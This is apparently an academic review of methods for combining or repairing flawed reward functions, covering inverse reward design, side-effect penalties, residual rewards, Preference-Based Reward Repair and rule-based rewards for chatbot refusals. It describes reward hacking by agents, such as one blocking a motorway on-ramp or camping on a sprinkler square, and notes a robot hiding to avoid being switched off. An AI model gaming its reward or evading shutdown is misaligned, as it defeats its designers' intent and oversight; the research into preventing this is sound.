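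| Method | Strongest version of informativeness | Independent errors | Intermediate trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Medium | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convex combinations | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Mix-and-match combinations | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

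No method has both the strong version of informativeness and support for independent errors. MIRD-IF has all four properties only under the weak version of informativeness, which rarely applies because it requires every mix-and-match reward to produce the same behaviour.

### Booking Alice's flight

These methods behave differently when applied to Alice's choice between the four flights. She says she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of [−1, −9] on dollars and hours, but her past bookings give [−9, −1].

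| Flight | Reward from her statement | Reward from her bookings | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The averaged reward is [−5, −5], which values an hour at a dollar. It ranks the $2 flight first, which neither source does, and ranks each source's top flight joint last. Alice might want exactly that, but the additive method can't represent uncertainty about whether she does.

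Krasheninnikov and colleagues use the flights to argue for keeping intermediate trade-offs, but don't calculate which flight each method would book. The Gaussian method gives the $2 flight a 92% probability of being the right one and the $6 flight 8%, leaving a chance of about one in 250,000 that either source's favourite is right. This confidence depends on the arbitrary scale of the input rewards. Dividing both by ten changes neither source's choice, but widens the posterior so much that it gives a 24% chance that Alice likes paying more.

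Uniform points chooses among four rewards: the two inputs, plus [−1, −1] and [−9, −9]. The $2 flight is best under both of the last two, so it gets 50% of the probability, the $1 and $9 flights get 25% each, and the $6 flight gets none. Convex combinations do best here. With the Beta parameters from the experiments, each of the four flights is best for between 16% and 33% of the sampled rewards. Because there are only two features, moving from one input to the other passes through every intermediate ratio of the two weights. With more features, the ratios would all change together, and many combinations of ratios would never appear.

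When MIRD fits a reward to an even mix of the two preferred flights, which averages $5 and 5 hours, the reward oddly treats both dollars and hours as good. Under this reward, a robot must book the $1 flight half the time and the $9 flight half the time. The two flights have equal rewards only if a dollar and an hour have equal weights. If both weights are negative, the $2 flight wins, because its dollars and hours add up to 7, while those of each of the other two add up to 10. The $1 and $9 flights can tie for first place only if both weights are positive.

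At k = 1, the fitted weights are about [+2.26, +2.26]. A robot with these weights books each of the two flights almost half the time, so it matches the mixture almost perfectly, but it does this by treating cost and delay as desirable. If the choices in the mixture are exactly optimal rather than slightly noisy, the fitted weights grow without limit in the direction [1, 1] unless a prior constrains them. Uneven mixtures have the same problem, because the dollars and hours still add up to 10 in any mixture of the two flights.

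On the original four flights, this does no more harm than Theorem 2 allows. If Alice really values an hour at a dollar, both flights cost her the equivalent of $10, which is $3 worse than the $2 flight. But if an airline adds a flight that costs $20 and takes 15 hours, the fitted reward ranks it first. The fitted reward would also be a poor starting point for asking Alice questions, since her answers would have to overturn its implication that she enjoys delays. MIRD preserves the two sources' behavior in the training environment, but in this example it loses the one thing their weights agree on.

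### Acting without closing off options

A robot that is unsure about the reward can't always wait for answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody wants a household robot that must learn how to paint the walls before it can bake a cake. The robot should start on the cake and stop only before a step it can't undo.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, propose a way to do this. They imagine a designer who corrects the reward after seeing mistakes, which helps only if the robot hasn't already broken something that the corrected reward depends on. Their robot therefore has a set of auxiliary rewards Rᵢ as well as its main one. It calculates how much an action changes its ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing (∅):

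Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total reward the robot can get under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. The robot maximises its main reward minus λ times the penalty, rescaled so that the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. The auxiliary rewards needn't include the correct one. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, five random ones were enough to prevent side effects, presumably because an accident such as wedging a crate in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve.

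Krasheninnikov and colleagues replace the random rewards with rewards from the combined distribution and count only losses of ability:

Impact(s, a) = E_w[max(Q_w(s, ∅) − Q_w(s, a), 0)]

They also subtract λ × Impact when the robot picks an action instead of building the penalty into the reward. A penalty inside the reward discourages any plan that will have a large impact at some point. Their robot can begin such a plan and pause at the step where options would disappear.

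Penalising only losses has a drawback that Turner and colleagues anticipated. It doesn't discourage a robot about to be switched off from hiding, which would let the robot achieve more of everything. Penalising gains as well does discourage this, but the experiments below have no off switch, so they don't test the difference.

The result also depends on λ, which a designer normally sets by hand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques with guaranteed error rates. Here, the guarantee applies to the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

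### Learning a reward from the state of the world

One experiment takes an input reward from the state of the environment. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have already arranged the places where they live to suit themselves. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it on purpose. If the lawn between the garden gate and the front door has no worn track, the residents have probably been taking the path.

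Their algorithm, reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP), treats the current state s₀ as the end of a trajectory that a person has followed for some time. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ over past trajectories ending in s₀ of P(trajectory | w)

It then searches for the weights that maximise this probability. In one gridworld, the robot saw that a battery was missing and a toy train was running, and inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running. Two methods that penalise side effects treated changing the battery as one, so they let the train stop when the designed reward didn't include the train.

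RLSP learns nothing about accidents that the person had no chance to cause. When a vase stood far from any route Alice might have taken, the robot inferred almost no penalty for breaking it and walked through it. This problem went away when the robot didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she passed the vase.

According to Shah and colleagues, a reward learned in this way conflicts with a designed one almost by default, because the inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, while a designer writes a reward to get something changed. They tried adding the two rewards, and also using the designed reward as the centre of a Gaussian prior for the inference. The Gaussian version assumes that Alice's own reward is probably close to the one she wrote for the robot. But she probably wrote the robot's reward because she wanted something different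 from the status quo, so this version may be less principled than it looks. The two methods performed about equally well, though adding the rewards was slightly more robust.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) introduces a later version that learns to simulate backwards from the observed state, so it doesn't need a complete model of the environment. It performed fairly well on simulated robots using a small number of states, though information from the state can't completely replace other reward supervision.

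### Cake, toast and pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the seven methods in a gridworld called Cooking. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone, so making dough rules out pasta. The features count the items of each kind. Every test used the option-preserving planner with five random seeds.

In one set-up, the first reward gives cake 3, toast 0 and pasta 1, while the second gives cake 0, toast 3 and pasta 1. Two of the desiderata then require opposite behaviour. Support for independent errors requires the robot to leave the flour alone, because mixing values from the two rewards can give cake 0, toast 0 and pasta 1, which makes pasta the best dish. Strong informativeness requires the robot to make dough, because optimising either input reward leads to cake or toast, and both need dough.

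The methods behaved as the theory predicts. MIRD-IF, the Gaussian method, mix-and-match combinations and uniform points kept the flour. MIRD and convex combinations made dough and stopped there, while the additive method, which has only one reward and so no options to preserve, went on to make cake or toast. Whether it is better to keep the flour or make dough depends on how the sources erred, since pasta is the right dish only if one overrated cake and the other overrated toast. A designer who thinks that likely should choose MIRD-IF, and one who expects at least one source to be right overall should choose MIRD.

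Another test used RLSP, which inferred a reward of about 0.1 for cakes because the kitchen already contained one. A handwritten reward gave cakes 1. Both sources therefore favored cakes, and the robot made another one under every method except the Gaussian one. The Gaussian posterior for the value of a cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cakes were bad, so the robot was too uncertain to make another.

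The last test changed the relative size of the rewards. One source gave toast a reward of 1, and the other gave cake a reward between 0.01 and 0.7. The sources disagreed as completely as before, so the robot should have made dough and stopped. With the additive method, the robot always made toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, it made toast least often, because these methods compare behaviours, and a reward of 0.01 for cake produces the same cake-making as a reward of 1. MIRD did better than MIRD-IF because two of the four mix-and-match rewards favour toast, one favours cake and one favours neither, which biases MIRD-IF toward toast.

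Both versions sometimes did nothing, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues trace to the fitting step. If all the simulated trajectories in a sample make toast, the algorithm may fit them with a negative weight on dough, even though neither input reward penalised dough. As in the flight example, the fitted reward reproduces the behaviour with weights that nobody intended.

These tests confirm that the methods have the properties in the table and illustrate why those properties might matter, but they are weak evidence that the methods help people get what they want. The researchers built the environment to demonstrate the desiderata, and in each test they defined success as the behaviour that a particular desideratum requires. They did not measure regret under a range of true rewards, and no real person supplied either input.

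### Where the method stops working

MIRD needs rewards that are linear in known features, an environment whose dynamics the robot knows, and few enough states to list. Larger problems would require approximations, and each draw from the distribution requires solving a separate inverse reinforcement learning problem, which could take too much computation with neural networks. MIRD uses its input rewards only to generate trajectories, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a policy learned by imitating a person could replace one of them. The method could therefore, in principle, combine a designed reward with demonstrations directly.

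They also didn't test active learning, one of the two uses they designed the desiderata for. A robot that asks Alice about her flight needs a distribution that includes her real trade-off, and MIRD's may not include it. Convex combinations or MIRD-IF might work better here, but the experiments don't show whether they do. Combining rewards for different environments, as Ratner and colleagues do, is an easier problem, because rewards that look contradictory can each be right for their own environment.

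Every method here relies on the sources making different mistakes. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) explicitly assumes a limit on how far each source's answers deviate in total from those of an ideal judge. Occasional errors can stay within that limit, but a constant bias adds to the total with every answer.

MIRD sets no such limit on errors, and its strong informativeness makes errors shared by both input rewards permanent. Suppose the designer's reward and the reward learned from the user disagree about the lawn, but both lead the delivery robot to drive past a child's sandpit at full speed. Every reward in the MIRD distribution then leads to the same speed there. The robot may stop to ask about the lawn, but it won't ask about its speed because it has no uncertainty about it.

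## Learning a correction on top of the designed reward

Multitask inverse reward design starts from two finished rewards. Other methods keep the designer's formula and go on collecting people's comparisons, which they use to train a separate correction term g:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_designed(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here the robot takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′, and r̂ is the repaired reward. This form can represent any true reward, because any true reward equals the designed one plus some correction. Learning only the correction may be easier than learning the whole reward. The delivery robot's designed reward already penalizes delay by a sensible amount, so the correction g only has to be zero on paving and negative on grass. A method that learned the whole reward from comparisons would need extra comparisons to learn that delay is bad.

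In the two methods below, g is a neural network that takes the state and action directly as input, so nobody has to list "grass" as a reward feature beforehand, as long as the state records it. But a network can represent almost any correction, and a few hundred comparisons are compatible with a huge number of them. These corrections may differ completely in situations that nobody has compared. The learned correction therefore depends a lot on which corrections a method favours and which pairs of trajectories it shows to people.

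### A limited correction to a rough guess

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, call the designed reward the prior reward, r⁰, and the correction the residual, r′. Their argument for adding the two is Bayesian. If the true reward follows a normal distribution centred on r⁰ with variance σ², and people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, then the most probable residual minimises:

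−Σ log P(answer | r⁰ + r′) + r′² / 2σ²

This is the same compromise as in the update for physical pushes, with a function in place of a weight vector. A smaller σ means more trust in the designer.

In practice, Cao and colleagues drop the squared penalty and end the network with a tanh function, which keeps the residual between −1 and 1 at every step. Within that range, large corrections are penalized no more than small ones, but no amount of evidence can push a correction beyond it. If the designed reward is 5 for a step that is worth nothing, the residual can only bring it down to 4. To guard against this, they divide r⁰ by its standard deviation whenever that is above 1. Rescaling works when the reward is large in general, but not when a rare reward is many standard deviations above the usual one, which a bug in a simulator could easily produce.

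The residual network takes the value of r⁰ as an input alongside the state and action, so it can learn rules about the designed reward as a whole. For example, if the designer got the sign wrong everywhere and r⁰ stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the rule r′ = −2r⁰ fixes the mistake exactly, because r⁰ − 2r⁰ = −r⁰.

Cao and colleagues tried something close to this by negating a handwritten reward. A simulated robot arm still reached a 100% success rate at pressing a button. It also recovered in a door-unlocking task, but more slowly than a robot that learned its whole reward from comparisons. Thousands of comparisons can therefore correct a backwards reward, though having no handwritten reward may be better than starting with a backwards one.

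### Three sources for the starting reward

The designed reward doesn't have to come from a person. Cao and colleagues tried three sources:

- **A handwritten formula.** For arm tasks, it penalises the distance from the hand to the object and from the object to its goal. For walking robots, it penalises a leaning torso and doesn't mention walking.
- **A language model.** GPT-5 received a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without the true reward. The researchers sampled five reward functions, kept the one that ran best and never revised it.
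- **Imitation.** Inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward from demonstrations, usually 50 of them. The demonstrator was an agent that had already trained on the true reward, so these demonstrations were much cleaner than a person's would be.

The residual may have to undo part of the designed reward, as with GPT-5's reward for a two-legged walker. GPT-5 correctly included forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but it added them together, whereas the true reward multiplies posture by speed. Under the sum, a robot that stands still at the right height gets about half of the maximum reward, and the residual has to cancel some of that before the robot can learn to walk. In the walking tasks, the robot learned more slowly with GPT-5's reward than with the handwritten one, although GPT-5's rewards worked best in the arm tasks where the robot had full information about object positions.

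The main comparison was with PEBBLE, an established method that learns a complete reward from comparisons. It covered eight simulated tasks with 10 runs each, and a script answered every question by comparing the total true reward in two short clips. All three kinds of starting reward led to faster learning than PEBBLE. In two arm tasks with full information about object positions, robots trained on the starting rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the residual raised success to 100%. In two tasks where the robot worked from camera images, robots trained on the handwritten or GPT-5 reward alone stayed near 0%, while those with the residual learned both tasks.

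A more obvious way to use a rough reward is to train a network to reproduce it and then adjust the same network with comparisons. On the button task, this stalled at 20% success with an imitation reward, while the additive version reached 100% with the same reward. The gradient, the signal used to update the network, fell almost to zero when training switched from demonstrations to comparisons, a switch the additive version avoids by keeping r⁰ fixed.

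The starting reward also protected the robot from bad answers, up to a point. These are final success rates on the button task:

| Simulated answers | No starting reward | Handwritten | GPT-5 | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry noise, mostly on close calls | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 86.6% |
| 10% of answers reversed | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% of answers reversed | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

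The first row builds on PEBBLE and the other two on MRN, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Reversed answers do more harm than Bradley–Terry noise because they affect obvious cases as often as close ones. When 15% of answers are reversed, the residual learns enough errors to spoil a starting reward that was helping.

### Volunteers and a physical arm

In one test, Cao and colleagues replaced the script with five volunteers, who compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window. With 400 answers per training run, the robot trained with a residual learned faster and succeeded more often than the one trained with PEBBLE. The interface displayed each clip's total reward as a hint for close calls, so the answers weren't fully independent of the true reward. But the volunteers didn't always follow the hint, and in one type of comparison most of them chose the lower-scoring clip because the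 other one looked clumsy.

They also trained policies in simulation, using simulated answers, and ran those policies on a physical Franka arm. The designed rewards were deliberately crude. For reaching a cube, the reward measured distance along only one axis, and for the other two tasks it measured only how close the hand was to the cube.

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
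| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push a cube to a goal | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push a cube to a goal | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a goal | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a goal | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

The biggest gain is in the hardest task, where PEBBLE never succeeded at any of the checkpoints tested. A robot that is still waving its arm about gives people nothing useful to compare, whereas one that already moves its hand to the cube will sometimes pick it up. (Cao and colleagues describe each figure as an average over 100 trials, but 33.3% isn't a possible result of 100 trials. All the figures would fit 60.)

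Most of these designed rewards are incomplete but point the robot in roughly the right direction. The delivery robot's reward instead gives the highest score to driving over the lawn.

### Repairing a reward that leads the wrong way

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill look at designed rewards that produce very bad behaviour when an agent optimises them. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), assumes that the designer also has a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task that needn't be good. It repeats four steps:

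1. Train a policy on the designed reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Run that policy and the reference policy several times each.
3. Ask a person to compare every run of one with every run of the other.
4. Train a new correction on all the answers collected so far.

Before training the correction, PBRR sorts the comparisons into two sets. D⁺ contains the pairs that the designed reward ranks in the same order as the person, and D⁻ contains the pairs it misranks. The share of pairs in D⁺ measures how often the reward agrees with the person. The sorting always uses the original designed reward, so each pair stays in its set as the correction changes.

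The correction then minimises a loss with three terms:

L(g) = −Σ log P(answer | r_designed + g)
 + λ₁ × average over D⁺ of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²]
 + λ₂ × average over D⁻ of [g(τ_preferred)²]

Here g(τ) is the discounted sum of corrections along trajectory τ. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which is lower when the reward makes the person's answers more probable. The λ₁ term penalises corrections to both trajectories in pairs that the designed reward already ranked correctly. In misranked pairs, the λ₂ term penalises corrections only to the trajectory the person preferred. Neither penalty applies to the rejected trajectories in D⁻, so most of the correction should occur there.

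### One misranked pair

In the delivery example, the designed reward subtracts one unit per minute. The lawn route scores −2 and the path −4, but the user prefers the path. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the designed reward gives this preference a probability of 12%. To raise that to 88%, the correction must increase the path's score relative to the lawn's by four units, so that the path scores two units higher.

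There are many ways to produce that swing. The table compares three of them and adds a shortcut that takes three minutes, which nobody has compared with any other method.

| Correction | Lawn | Path | Alley | λ₂ term (λ₂ = 10) | Robot's next route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −4 | −3 | 0 | Lawn |
| Raise the path by 4 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 160 | Path |
| Change each by 2 | −4 | −2 | −3 | 40 | Path |
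| Lower the lawn by 4 | −6 | −4 | −3 | 0 | Alley |

All three corrections explain the user's answer equally well, since the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two scores, but they lead to different behaviour. Raising the path's score makes it the best route the robot knows of, so the robot never finds out whether the alley is better. Lowering the lawn's score leaves the rest of the designed reward unchanged, so the robot tries the next-fastest route, the alley. If the alley is fine, the robot has found a better route than the path. If the alley runs through a neighbour's vegetable patch, the next comparison lowers its score too.

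This works well when the designed reward errs by being too generous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a reward optimistic if it is at least as high as the true reward for every transition. They argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve errors in this direction. In one case, a racing agent circles the same checkpoints to collect points instead of finishing the race. The delivery robot's reward is also optimistic, because it gives grass a weight of zero when the weight should be negative.

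The loss has some weaknesses. If the user always rejects the lawn, the first term keeps falling as the lawn's score drops, so the lawn's final penalty depends partly on how long the correction trains. A penalty of 40 would fit the user's answer as well as a penalty of 4, but it would stop the robot from crossing grass even to save half an hour. If the user picks the lawn by mistake, that pair goes into D⁺, and the λ₁ term pulls the correction on both routes toward zero. The λ terms also square the total correction for a whole trajectory, so they allow large positive and negative corrections within it as long as these cancel out.

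The preference for lowering scores has to weaken over time, since some designed rewards undervalue good behaviour. PBRR sets both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. With 20 such pairs the weights are 0.5, and with 1,000 they are 0.01, at which point the answers can raise a score almost as easily as lower one. The rule fails if the designed reward misranks every pair, because D⁺ is then empty and the formula divides by zero.

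### Why compare with a reference policy

Comparisons with a reference policy help because they show the exploit alongside different behavior. If the current policy always drives over lawns, any two of its own runs will both cross lawns, so comparing them gives little information about whether it should drive on lawns at all.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a choice among n actions to illustrate how PBRR could reduce the number of comparisons needed. The designed reward ranks a bad action first and the best action second, while the reference policy takes a third action that is better than the bad one. PBRR needs one comparison to lower the bad action's reward, and the learned policy then moves to the best action. With random pairs, it would take n/2 comparisons on average to reach one that includes the bad action, or about 50 for 100 actions. The example is favorable to PBRR because it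 depends on the designed reward ranking the best action second.

The PBRR paper also gives an example where the method gets stuck, and the delivery robot could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the user's favourite is a five-minute route behind the garages, where the robot doesn't wake the baby. After the first correction, the robot takes the alley, and the user prefers it to the path. The designed reward already ranked those two correctly, so the λ₁ term discourages any further change. The robot keeps using the alley and never tries the five-minute route, because no comparison has raised that route's low score.

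### Four tasks with known flaws

The main experiments use four simulated environments in which earlier researchers had found reward hacking:

| Environment | Flaw in the designed reward | What the policy does | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates real governments' strategies |
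| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the on-ramp so that nobody can merge | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers |
| Tomato gridworld | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands on a sprinkler square | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

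The researchers simulated every comparison from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry model, so no people gave feedback. In each round, they took k runs from each of two policies and compared all k² pairs. This made 361 comparisons for the gridworld and traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The pandemic task needed only 158 simulated runs per round, but a person would have had to judge all 6,241 pairs.

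PBRR's competitors fall into two groups. Some don't use the designed reward at all, and others use it differently:

- Online-RLHF learns a reward from scratch and asks about the pairs on which several reward networks disagree most. It can also use runs from the reference policy.
- Online-State-Constraint also learns from scratch, but penalises the policy for straying from the reference policy's behaviour.
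- State-Constrained-PPO optimises the designed reward with the same kind of penalty and asks no questions.
- The residual method of Cao and colleagues learns an additive correction with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. One version adds the penalty for straying from the reference policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to help choose the penalty's form and strength, which gave the methods with a penalty an advantage. They also chose network sizes and learning rates for all the reward-learning methods using runs from a policy trained on the true reward, which nobody would have in practice.

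### Results

Scores are scaled so that 0 is the reference policy's performance and 1 is that of a policy trained on the true reward. The main results are averages over three random seeds. After two rounds of correction, PBRR scored far higher than every other method on three of the four tasks, and Online-RLHF matched it on the fourth, traffic. By the end, PBRR had matched or beaten every other method on all four tasks and had beaten the reference policy on each.

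Three seeds is very few for reinforcement learning, where results vary a lot from run to run. The researchers later added six more and averaged the middle five of the nine results, though this comparison covered fewer rounds in every task except the gridworld. PBRR was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round on every task except traffic, and no competitor was significantly better than PBRR after the first answers came in. Being significantly better in just one round is a lenient standard because each round is another chance to meet it, but from the second round on, PBRR's average was never below a competitor's.

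The gridworld is simple enough to show how the other methods failed. After about 1,800 comparisons, Online-RLHF had trained on many pairs in which the run that visited more tomatoes was better. The true reward counts only the first visit to a tomato square, but Online-RLHF learned to reward entering one even on repeat visits, so the agent stayed on one tomato. Its performance also rose and fell from round to round, which would be a serious problem for anyone who couldn't check it against the true reward.

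The residual method failed because people compared only runs in which the agent went straight to the sprinkler, passing a few tomatoes on the way. The comparisons favoured runs that visited more of these tomatoes, so the correction raised the reward along the same route. This gave the agent even less reason to go anywhere else, and nobody ever compared a run that reached the tomatoes at the top of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method did well in Cao and colleagues' robot tasks because the designed rewards there already led the robot toward the goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also kept the tanh function that limits the residual, which may have contributed to the failure.

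### Which parts of the method matter

PBRR differs from the residual method in its loss and in its choice of comparisons, and the researchers tested each separately. With PBRR's comparisons but the ordinary loss, performance was lower and less stable on all four tasks. In the gridworld, the reference policy visits only three tomatoes. Early on, people prefer its runs to the sprinkler runs, so the ordinary loss raises the reward for those three tomatoes. The agent then starts copying the reference policy instead of looking for the other tomatoes, much as the delivery robot settles for the path.

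Even with PBRR's loss, the residual methods were less efficient than PBRR, except in traffic. So the traffic result is weaker, both because learning from scratch was competitive there and because the comparisons with the reference policy weren't essential.

The two λ terms were less important individually. Removing one of them lowered performance only in the pandemic task, where the λ₁ term mattered more, and in the insulin task, where the λ₂ term mattered more. In the other two tasks, either term was enough.

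More surprisingly, replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy doesn't need to perform well, as long as its behaviour provides a useful contrast. This is convenient in a simulator, but neither a random insulin policy nor the early policies that PBRR trains on the flawed reward could be used on real patients.

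They also tried designed rewards that were not optimistic. In the gridworld, they gave three of the nine tomatoes a negative reward, and PBRR still came close to the best possible performance but needed more comparisons. In traffic, they removed the reward for speed, and one round of comparisons repaired it. In the pandemic test, they made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller. By their definition that is an optimistic error, because a smaller penalty means a higher reward, so the test doesn't show much about pessimistic errors.

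Two other changes did lower performance. When the designed reward was a random neural network with no information about the task, PBRR didn't get close to the best performance in the gridworld, and the researchers say learning from scratch would probably be better there. Noisier answers also did harm. Halving β, so that the simulated person's accuracy on a pair they used to get right 90% of the time fell to 75%, made the gridworld results clearly worse, but reducing it by about a tenth made no difference.

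### Training for longer on the repaired reward

A repaired reward should still work when someone trains a new policy on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained policies with new random seeds and got nearly the best possible performance in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. When they continued training well beyond the number of steps used during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

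A likely reason is that the comparisons had corrected only the errors that policies could find within the original amount of training. A policy that trains for longer can reach behaviour that nobody has compared, where the repaired reward may be as wrong as the designed one. The researchers recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it limits how hard anyone should optimise the reward, and a real task would have no true reward for checking whether a policy had passed that limit.

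### What the theorems cover

The paper proves two kinds of result, and neither applies fully to the main experiments.

One result limits cumulative regret, the total true reward lost while PBRR is learning. It needs a version of the algorithm with explicit exploration. That version keeps track of every policy that could still be the best one, given the answers so far. It also measures how uncertain it is about the difference between any two of them. It compares the current policy with the reference policy only if both could still be the best and their uncertainty is within a factor C₁ of the largest available. Otherwise, it asks about the most uncertain pair. If returns are linear in known features and people follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with high probability:

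regret after T rounds ≤ C₁ × K × √T

The bound leaves out logarithmic factors, and K depends on the number of features and on how large the features and weights can be. After 100 times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is 10 times higher, so the bound on average regret per round falls to a tenth. But K can be very large, because one factor in it is about 400 when returns can reach 6 and about 485 million when they can reach 20.

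This bound matches an earlier algorithm's apart from C₁, which is at least 1, so it can only loosen the bound. The theorem therefore shows that comparing with the reference policy does limited harm, but not that it helps. The main experiments used neither explicit exploration nor linear returns, because finding all the policies that could still be the best is impractical with neural networks.

A separate test met both conditions, in three randomly generated problems with six states and 729 possible policies. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T. To get this result, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to use much narrower confidence margins than the theorem allows, because with the theorem's margins the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy. They acknowledge that the test doesn't verify the theorem's constants.

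The other result covers the version they ran, which has no explicit exploration. If the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. This is because the current policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so each of its runs scores at least as high under that reward as any run of the reference policy. The repaired reward also agrees with all the person's answers, and those answers agree with the true reward. Each run of the current policy is therefore at least as good as any run of the reference policy under the true reward, so the current policy is also at least as good on average.

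The guarantee requires noiseless answers based on regret. For each decision in a run, the person must work out how much worse it was than the best one available, then prefer the run with the smaller total. If the delivery robot makes all the right choices but a gate jams, someone judging by regret doesn't count the delay against it, but someone judging by total reward does. The proof also assumes that people compare every run the two policies could produce and that the correction fits every answer.

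Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this analysis covers their main experiments. Their algorithm matches the one analyzed, but the simulated answers were noisy and based on total reward, because regret took too much computation in these environments. Even when the guarantee holds, it is modest. The policy may never stop changing, and a policy at least as good as the reference policy may still be poor when the reference policy is random.

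### A correction written by a language model

*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) also keeps the designer's reward, but a language model writes the added term from a plain-language request, such as "slightly prefer low-income mothers". An existing solver optimises the sum. The system then adds to the prompt a written description of how task performance and coverage of the favoured group have changed, and the language model writes a new term. VORTEX treats the designer's goal and the new request as separate objectives and looks for a trade-off between them, whereas PBRR assumes that the designed reward is wrong.

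In a simulated health programme that could call 400 of 800 mothers each week, 22% of the calls went to low-income mothers under the designer's reward alone. Adding a request to favour them raised this to 75% and somewhat lowered total performance. Xiong and Tambe prove that the process converges to a trade-off in which neither objective can improve without harming the other, but only if the solver is perfect and the written feedback points, on average, in roughly the right direction. A log from one of their own runs gives some reason to doubt the feedback. The share of calls to older mothers had already passed its 50% target, yet the feedback still recommended a larger bonus for them, and the language model returned exactly the same numbers.

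## Written rules and learned preference scores in language-model training

Developers who train language models face the same conflict, but they often start with a score learned from people's comparisons, rather than a designer's reward function, and correct it with written rules or automatic checks.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

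Each method below assigns weights to the two sources or gives one priority, rather than inferring a posterior over the true reward. A disagreement between the sources therefore doesn't make the system less certain or lead it to ask anyone a question.

### Adding rules to a preference score

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that OpenAI developed to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse. The developers write a policy that sorts requests into those the chatbot should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those that need a gentler refusal, such as questions about self-harm. They then break the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user". Another language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is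 true of an answer. These probabilities serve as the features φᵢ in the total reward:

R_total = R_preference + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

This has the same additive form as a learned correction, but here the developers' rules correct a score learned from people.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generate four answers to each prompt. If the chatbot should refuse, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with disallowed content. The policy determines how they should rank, and the weights minimise the average of this loss over all pairs of unequal rank:

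max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes.

The preference score needed correcting because the reward model in the main experiments had learned from comparisons of helpfulness alone, with no unsafe requests among them. It didn't separate ideal refusals from flawed ones or from disallowed answers. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the rules have just two features, with a weight of −1.5 for criticising the user and −4 for disallowed content. The numbers are invented:

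| Answer | Preference score | Rule reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal that criticises the user | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Instructions for the bomb | 2 | −4 | −2 |

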